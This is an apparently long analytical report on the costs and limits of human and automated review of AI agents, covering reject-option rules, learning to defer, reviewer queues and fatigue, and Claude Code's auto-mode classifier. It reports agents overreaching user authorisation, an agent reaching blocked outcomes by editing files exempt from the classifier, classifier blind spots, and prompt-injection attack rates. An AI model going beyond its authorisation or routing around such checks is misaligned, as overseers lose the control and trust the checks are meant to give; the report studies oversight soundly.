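Small refunds become worth reviewing once the shop can pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose that 40% of the small refunds flagged by the price rule are wrong. In the cost test, p is then the alert's precision, so each review prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 0.9 × €40, or €14.40, and costs €2.24. Of the shop's 400 requests a day, perhaps 40 exceed €100 and the rule flags another 8. Reviewing those 48 takes 2.4 hours, compared with 20 hours for all 400. Nobody checks the other 352, which contain about two errors every five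 days.

The test can also help decide when to review. A clerk who checks the large refunds in the afternoon delays nobody but is too late to stop the email. If €30 of the €250 loss comes from breaking the promise in that email, checking before it is sent prevents an extra 0.03 × 0.9 × €30, or €0.81, of loss. The wait costs €0.50, so the early check is better by €0.31, but a slightly longer queue would reverse that.

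The losses in the table depend on one another. A mistake in finding the order costs only €5 because the shop expects a later check to expose it, and the figure would rise if the shop dropped that check. An early error can also spoil many later actions, for instance if the agent saves a wrong note about the refund policy and keeps using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of this, in which unreviewed actions become more harmful as their share grows:

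cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, c is the cost of reviewing an action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), it is best to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, the best value of a can lie between 0 and 1, at (c − h) / (2 × β × h). With β at about 1.5, the agent should take 78% of actions alone when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error and that all actions are equally risky. I wouldn't use it to set a percentage, but it gives a reason to break up long chains of unreviewed actions.

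### The share of running costs that goes to review

There is little public information on what organisations spend on checking agents. *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, often make up another 20–25%.

Variable costs depend on how much work the agent does. They exclude the agent's fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain it. If fixed costs were as large as variable costs, oversight would account for only 35–38% of the total. The article gives no sample size or method, so its figure is a consultancy's estimate for one kind of agent. Oversight's share should be lower for agents that write code, because they use far more tokens.

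A high share suggests where a bank could look for savings, but it doesn't show that the bank reviews too much. The cost test compares the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, and McKinsey's figure includes only the cost. McKinsey advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify the reviews, which it considers more productive than focusing on cheaper models. For new bank customers, it expects experts to review 10–20% of the agent's runs, so the bank still has to decide which ones.

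### Chow's rule

The test becomes more precise if p is an estimate for each case instead of an average for all refunds above €100. The classic rule for using such estimates comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing, and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule that follows is to hand a case over if the machine's confidence in its best answer is below a threshold:

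threshold = 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error)

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which handing over a decision is a fifth as bad as making an error, so the system should decide only when it is more than 80% sure. Under the same assumption, a refund agent would pay if the chance that the customer is entitled to the money is above 80%, refuse if it is below 20%, and ask a person in between. It would pay at either 88% or 96%, so the estimate needs to be accurate only near the 20% and 80% thresholds.

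Chow's rule is the cost test applied to a perfect reviewer who causes no delay. Under this rule, a person would review every supplier payment in which the agent has less than 99.98% confidence. With the other costs included, the threshold is about 99.96% for the reviewer who catches 90% of errors and 99.83% for the one who catches 20%. An agent with a poor reviewer should therefore act alone more often, unless the reviewer can be improved.

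A single threshold is also too crude if one kind of error is worse than the other. In the river study, Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day is 100 times as bad as doing a review, and that a false alarm is 3 times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the software should then hand over a day it considers safe if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a day it considers dangerous only if that chance exceeds 33%.

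*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) acknowledges that in some applications it is difficult to set a penalty for handing a case to a person. An organisation can instead set the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the machine decides, and let the machine decide as many as possible within that limit. It can also cap the share of cases that people receive, which suits an employer whose reviewers have a fixed number of hours. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving the capped version too.

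When reviewers don't have time for every case, they should take those with the largest expected saving, which are often not the ones most likely to be wrong. Reviewing a flagged €40 refund with a 40% chance of error saves an expected €14.40 before costs, while reviewing a €2,000 refund with a 2% chance saves €36. Yu and colleagues prove that this ordering is optimal if reviewing one case doesn't affect the others. Under the same assumption, each additional review saves no more than the one before.

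All of this depends on the machine estimating realistically how often it is wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model received a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on cases of that kind. It made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or ask a person. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever the accuracy is below 75%.

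The models' thresholds varied widely, even within one family. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini mostly acted alone once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and giving it more room to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, a smaller Qwen model almost always chose correctly, but its share of correct choices fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, which agents at work seldom receive. Newer models than those in the study may have quite different thresholds, so a company would have to measure its own agent.

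### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is based on how unsure the machine is and doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Suppose the refund agent has two doubtful cases. On a photograph of a cracked kettle, the agent is right 70% of the time and a clerk 95%. On a faded foreign receipt, the agent is right 60% of the time and the clerk 55%. Ranking by confidence would put the receipt first in the clerk's queue, but only the photograph should go to the clerk, who is much more accurate than the agent on the photograph and slightly less accurate on the receipt.

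Learning to defer trains a model to hand over the cases that a person handles better. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one component makes predictions and another, the gate, chooses who decides. The training examples contain the correct answer and the person's answer. If the gate hands a case over, the person's mistake counts against the system, and if it keeps the case, the model's mistake counts. Training reduces the sum of these mistakes, so the gate learns where the person and the model are each weak. Madras and co-authors published an early version in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag another in 2020. A designer can add a penalty for each case handed over, since otherwise the gate would use the person for even the smallest improvement.

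The method needs many examples of people's decisions, and the logs may be a biased source. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that moderators on social platforms see only the posts that an algorithm passes to them, so the log contains no human judgement on the rest. The refund log has the same gap for the 352 refunds a day that no clerk opens.

More elaborate methods don't always beat a simple threshold. In the main test by Yu and colleagues, covering 1,208 days, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to review at a cost of 0.416 per day, with each review counted as 1. Their own method, which used six kinds of warning sign to predict the software's errors, ranked the errors slightly better than confidence alone, but sent 44% of days to review and had a cost of 0.567. Two methods adapted from learning to defer had costs of 1.048 and 1.310, higher than leaving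 every decision to software with a suitably cautious threshold (0.596). Those two had to work with a fixed prediction model and simulated experts, so the result doesn't fairly test learning to defer in its full form. Across 12 other prediction models, the six-sign method beat Chow's rule on six. It seems sensible to start with Chow's rule and require evidence before adopting anything more complicated.

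### How extra alerts turn into delay

So far we have treated D as fixed, but the delay depends on how many cases are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng point out that in moderation, the algorithm's choices determine how long a post waits for a human decision. This effect can be strong even in a very simple queue.

Suppose that alerts arrive at random and one reviewer deals with them in order. The reviewer can complete 20 an hour, an average of three minutes each, with some taking less and some much more. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from an alert's arrival to the completed review is:

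average time in minutes = 60 / (20 − alerts per hour)

Ten alerts an hour give an average of 6 minutes, and 18 give 30 minutes. At 20 or more, the queue grows without limit. If the time budget is 10 minutes, the results are:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to completion | Completed within 10 minutes | Number completed in time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
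| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 81% | 8.1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 57% | 8.5 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 28% | 5.1 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 15% | 2.9 |

The last column peaks at about 9, when the system sends 13 alerts an hour. If it sends more, the reviewer deals with fewer alerts in time, even though this imaginary reviewer never tires or loses interest. At 18 alerts an hour the reviewer is still idle for a tenth of the day, so a manager who looked only at workload might conclude that there was room for more.

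The figures are long-run averages. At 18 or 19 alerts an hour, a queue that starts empty each morning would take more than a working day to become that slow, so the last two rows apply to a desk that is open round the clock. A reviewer who skipped alerts whose time had run out, or took the most urgent first, would also do better than these figures.

Delay can reverse the result of the cost test. Assume that the $1 delay cost in the supplier example is for a 6-minute wait and rises in proportion to the wait. At 18 alerts an hour, D is $5 and the review costs $7.50, which is less than the $9 it saves. At 19, D is $10 and the review costs $12.50, which is more than it saves, even though the payments and the reviewer's skill haven't changed. Most of the added cost comes from the other 18 alerts, which now wait twice as long.

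Uneven review times lengthen the wait further. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a general formula for queues of this kind to people who check AI output:

average wait before the review starts = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

In this formula, ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v measures how much the review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The simple queue above has v = 1. Suppose instead that nine alerts in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21 minutes. The average is still three minutes, but v is 4, and at 18 alerts an hour the average time to completion rises from 30 minutes to about 70. A shop could avoid much of this added delay by giving the difficult cases to a second clerk.

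Bartolucci and Vivo also count the errors that reviewers miss, which come back later as repair work. Suppose handling a request by hand takes 8 minutes and checking the agent's version takes 3. If a tenth of the approved versions contain an error that takes an hour to repair, the agent's version needs an average of 9 minutes of human attention, so using the agent makes the queue longer.

Their model also predicts that, as the queue grows, a rational reviewer will let more low-risk and medium-risk cases through unread and spend less time on the risky ones, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. The catch rate d may therefore fall as volume rises, even if reviewers are neither lazy nor tired. This is a theoretical result about a reviewer who minimises total cost, and it isn't based on data from real reviewers.

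### Models of a reviewer who tires

Most work on learning to defer assumes that a person is as accurate on the hundredth case as on the first. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in a system called FALCON, which handles cases one at a time and chooses who decides each one based on the case and how many the person has already done. Each case the person takes slightly changes how well they will do on the next, so FALCON may save them for a difficult case later.

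In the simulation, the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. One of the curves starts at 90%, reaches 100% and ends near 70%. The person tires only from the cases they handle, by the same amount each time, and doesn't recover until the next session. During training, FALCON receives a reward for each correct decision and a penalty if its use of the person falls outside a set range.

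Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, from everyday objects to slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. They measured accuracy across every possible division of work between the person and the model. FALCON averaged 74.0% on the everyday objects, three points more than the best of four rival methods, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other collections. The lead on everyday objects depended on how fast the simulated person tired. When the methods had trained on the same pattern of fatigue, the lead was 0.8 points for a person who stayed alert and 5 points for one whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images.

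The people in these tests are simulated, and their fatigue follows the type of curve that FALCON trained on, which gives it an advantage. In another test, the researchers used a decline reported for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the decisions were still simulated.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to coding agents, where a guard program decides which commands need a person's approval. Turan collected 125 possible actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates everything at or above a threshold. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity, and then gets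 worse with each review:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action during the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer stops only a fifth of the dangerous ones for almost half of the session. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both actions that need approval and those that should be blocked as dangerous.

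| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard escalates everything. This pattern follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and nobody measured in people. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let nothing through. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers as the next step. The section on approving coding agents' commands covers what is known about how reviewers' attention declines in practice.

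The levels in the table are no more reliable than the shape. The reviewer starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer, and the labels are one person's opinion. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

At a capacity of 25 actions, the best policy still sends the reviewer 80, more than three times what they can handle well. This is because the guard is poor at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones, so withholding an action from a tired reviewer is often worse than showing it. With a better guard, far fewer actions would need to be escalated. The simulation also presents actions in a fixed order. Where actions can wait, a reviewer could check the most dangerous ones first, before getting tired.

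### Setting the number of alerts

An organisation can choose a threshold without a theory of fatigue if it measures the catch rate at more than one volume of alerts. This example uses the detector from earlier, with 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The catch rates are invented.

| Threshold | Alerts | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
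| High | 6 or 7 | 5 | 95% | 4.8 |
| Medium | 109 | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |
| Low | 1,010 | 9.9 | 50% | 5.0 |

The low threshold flags almost every dangerous action, but the reviewer stops about three fewer than with the medium threshold. To stop as many, the reviewer would have to keep a catch rate of 82% while reading nine times as many alerts. The shop can check whether the reviewer does this by running the same test with planted errors in a quiet week and in a busy one.

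## Coding agents: approving each command or leaving it to a classifier

To test reviewers, Anthropic showed one planted dangerous command to each of 1,053 people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code, and most of them approved it. In August 2026, partly because of this result, the company stopped asking users on several subscription plans to approve each command. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous ones, now checks the commands instead.

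Claude Code works in a programmer's project folder. If a user asks it to repair a login page, it reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands to test the result. Most commands are harmless, but one can delete a database or overwrite a colleague's work. By default, Claude Code therefore originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a long task and walk away. Some turned off all permission checks to avoid the interruptions.

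Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for teams. It removes most approval prompts but keeps an automatic check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through cloud providers, still had to switch it on themselves.

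On 22 October, Anthropic went further, announcing that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. The classifier can also replace a person in unattended work. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that a scheduled routine runs with every connected credential, such as a password or access key, and that where auto mode is available, a classifier approves the routine's actions instead of a person.

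### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The company's August figures put the rate at 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate is as ambiguous as the shop's override rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% therefore doesn't show whether people are approving by reflex.

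The settings people chose are better evidence that they wanted to stop reviewing. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The approval rate leaves out the commands that these users no longer looked at.

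Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. This suggests that people don't approve everything the agent shows them, but it isn't a catch rate either, since someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design. Plans probably get more attention than permission prompts because they are rarer and describe the work in ordinary language. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

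### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

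The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that only the classifier stopped 800 commands and only the testers stopped 6. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
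| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. One reason is that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people. They stopped 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those the classifier caught (137 of 937). If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

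Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If a person with the testers' catch rates reviewed every command alongside the classifier, they would answer about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped. At five seconds per prompt, that is more than 240 hours of work.

People also got worse as the session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer started out perfect and never fell below 20%, so it did better than these testers at every stage.

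Part of the decline may come from which testers reached the later prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click without reading get through 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It published the results in a product announcement without the list of commands, so outsiders can't check whether the selection favoured the classifier, which could have inflated its 89%. A favourable selection would not easily explain why people stopped so few commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Outside research also gives some support to the low human figure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan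 in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action.

More importantly, the testers had nothing to lose. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 31% of the 107 said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Programmers who could lose their own work may therefore stop more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers stopped, but they would have to stop about six and a half times that share to match the classifier.

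In the survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views on the subject. The survey contained no planted errors, so it didn't measure how many dangerous commands the careful readers would stop.

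Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but it covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database that real customers depend on. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

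Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. I give this comparison much less weight than the experiment.

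### How the classifier decides

Anthropic says the agent can always read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the project. The classifier checks everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

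The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

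| | False positive rate, real actions | Miss rate, 52 real cases | Miss rate, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces the number of wrongful blocks from 850 to 40. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous rises from about 1% to 17%. More dangerous actions also get through, because the second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, and it sometimes releases a dangerous one.

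Raising the first stage's threshold would also have reduced false positives, but it would have missed more dangerous actions than adding the second stage did. If we assume bell curves, as earlier, and treat the separate samples as comparable, a threshold high enough to bring the false positive rate to 0.4% would have missed about 41% of the dangerous actions. On the same assumptions, d′ rises from 2.9 for the first stage to 3.6 for both, so the second stage makes the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

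A person could in principle replace the second stage and review only the actions that the first stage flags, roughly 860 in 10,000. Almost 99% of those would be harmless. To match the second stage, the person would have to stop about nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Nothing in the experiment suggests that an ordinary user could do this after 50 prompts, let alone 860.

The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 of 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

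The figure also dates from March, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the project it was protecting. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 17%, because deliberate attacks differ from an agent's well-meant mistakes.

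In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to a project) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. As a result, when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't check whose job it is. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the relevant cue never reaches the overseer.

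### When the decision returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. Arantic, a third-party documentation site, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks and that auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

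This is a form of escalation, and false alarms should seldom trigger it. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless commands would produce 20 wrongful blocks. But the rule doesn't protect against misses, because a dangerous command that the classifier allows doesn't add to either count. The user finds out later, unless they are watching and interrupt the agent.

The number of blocks doesn't show whether the classifier is useful. At Gusto, a company that sells payroll software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is doing real work. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless commands and its errors were independent, false positives alone would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless commands. To find out whether the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the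 blocked commands were dangerous.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope. They wrote 32 requests for each of four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a project), cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The 128 requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake.

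In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also runs similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried out the tasks in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the authorised targets. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

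| | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Judged by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from the classifier | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The exempt file edits explain part of the result. Auto mode treats an edit inside the project folder as harmless because the user can reverse it through version control. But in the test environments, some of those files recorded which jobs were running or which objects were in storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited these files directly, which had the same effect as the command. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check.

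The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. The 32% is somewhat inflated because the agent often retried a blocked restart one service at a time, and each further block was counted. When requests concerned production systems or other shared resources, the classifier blocked more dangerous and safe actions alike. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75% and its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%, which is roughly the effect a lower threshold would have.

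Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks with all permission checks off and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks. The gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the share completed safely rose from 44% to 59%.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from very different samples. More than half of the actions in the stress test were dangerous, and Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and someone had noticed the problem in each. The 81% also includes the exempt file edits, whereas the 17% measures only the classifier. Ji and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much the result depends on the workload and don't claim that Anthropic measured wrongly. Their test used a single model, artificial tasks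 and the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

A team that mostly edits and tests its own code is probably closer to Anthropic's sample. A team whose agent cleans up shared servers has more reason to worry about the 81%. But the stress test doesn't show that such a team should return to manual approval, because it didn't measure how many of these actions people would stop. A user who sees only a command to cancel a job with a familiar-looking name could easily approve it too.

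### Showing what a command would do

Even a command the user explicitly requested can do more than they expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to publish a project with an existing tool, and the tool also overwrote one of the project's source files. In the other, a database update deleted three tables.

The proposed remedy is to run the command in an isolated environment first and give the approver, another language model, a short report of what changed. For the database, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked both commands, and the agent then completed both tasks safely. Two selected cases can't establish how often the approver would catch harmful commands, but the median approval took 3.2 seconds, which is quick enough for routine use.

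Such a report might also help human reviewers. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, or about 150 words, which a person can read in under a minute. The median full record of what the command did was 62.5 kilobytes, which would take most people more than half an hour to read. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action can be undone and how.

Training may also lead agents to attempt fewer dangerous actions. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, penalising it for using more access than a task needed. In tests on 500 other tasks, the share of runs with excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The improvement was smaller on tests designed by other researchers, and Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks. If the training works, dangerous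 commands will become rarer, so the precision of alerts will fall unless the classifier improves.

### How other coding agents handle approval

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice. In Auto-review mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, while Full Access lets the agent act without that check. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The test had 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review, so the reviewer cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

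No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and the result doesn't show that Anthropic's classifier is the better one. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

The products also differ in how long an approval lasts and what it covers. According to Salerno and colleagues, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish approval of a single action from permission that lasts for the session or longer. Standing permission reduces the number of prompts, but Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring it from repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue or time pressure. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to its own branch but can't change the project's main branch directly,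 so a person can review one finished change instead of every command that produced it. This restriction doesn't help with commands that take effect outside the project, such as sending data to another server.

Claude Code's users can combine several of these approaches. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks for approval, from the sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. Users can also write rules that forbid an action or always require a prompt, which are applied before the classifier. A team could forbid the agent to delete the production database, require a person's approval for every release to customers, and leave test runs to the classifier. This would fit Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

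The team's reviewers would see perhaps three prompts a day, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers stopped only 5% of dangerous commands. But the testers stopped only about 17% even early in a session, so fewer prompts may not be enough. The team could add a report of each command's effects, then plant a few dangerous release requests to see whether its reviewers stop them.

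## Coding agents: interrupting a running task, and agents that stop to ask

A programmer who no longer approves each command can still stop the agent while it works. Users of Claude Code interrupt it more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question.

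### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic divides each session into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic compared new and experienced users by looking at the interactive sessions of everyone who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so that mode's classifier did not affect these figures.

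Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it runs and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also watch more closely, but the change of settings alone could produce their higher rate. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, whatever their experience. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, raising the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% raises the overall rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Anthropic didn't publish separate rates for the two settings.

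The comparison may also be between different people. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have interrupted more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is easier to test than agents' work in most other fields.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. For privacy reasons, staff could not check the underlying sessions by hand. The most common reasons were:

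| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
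| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

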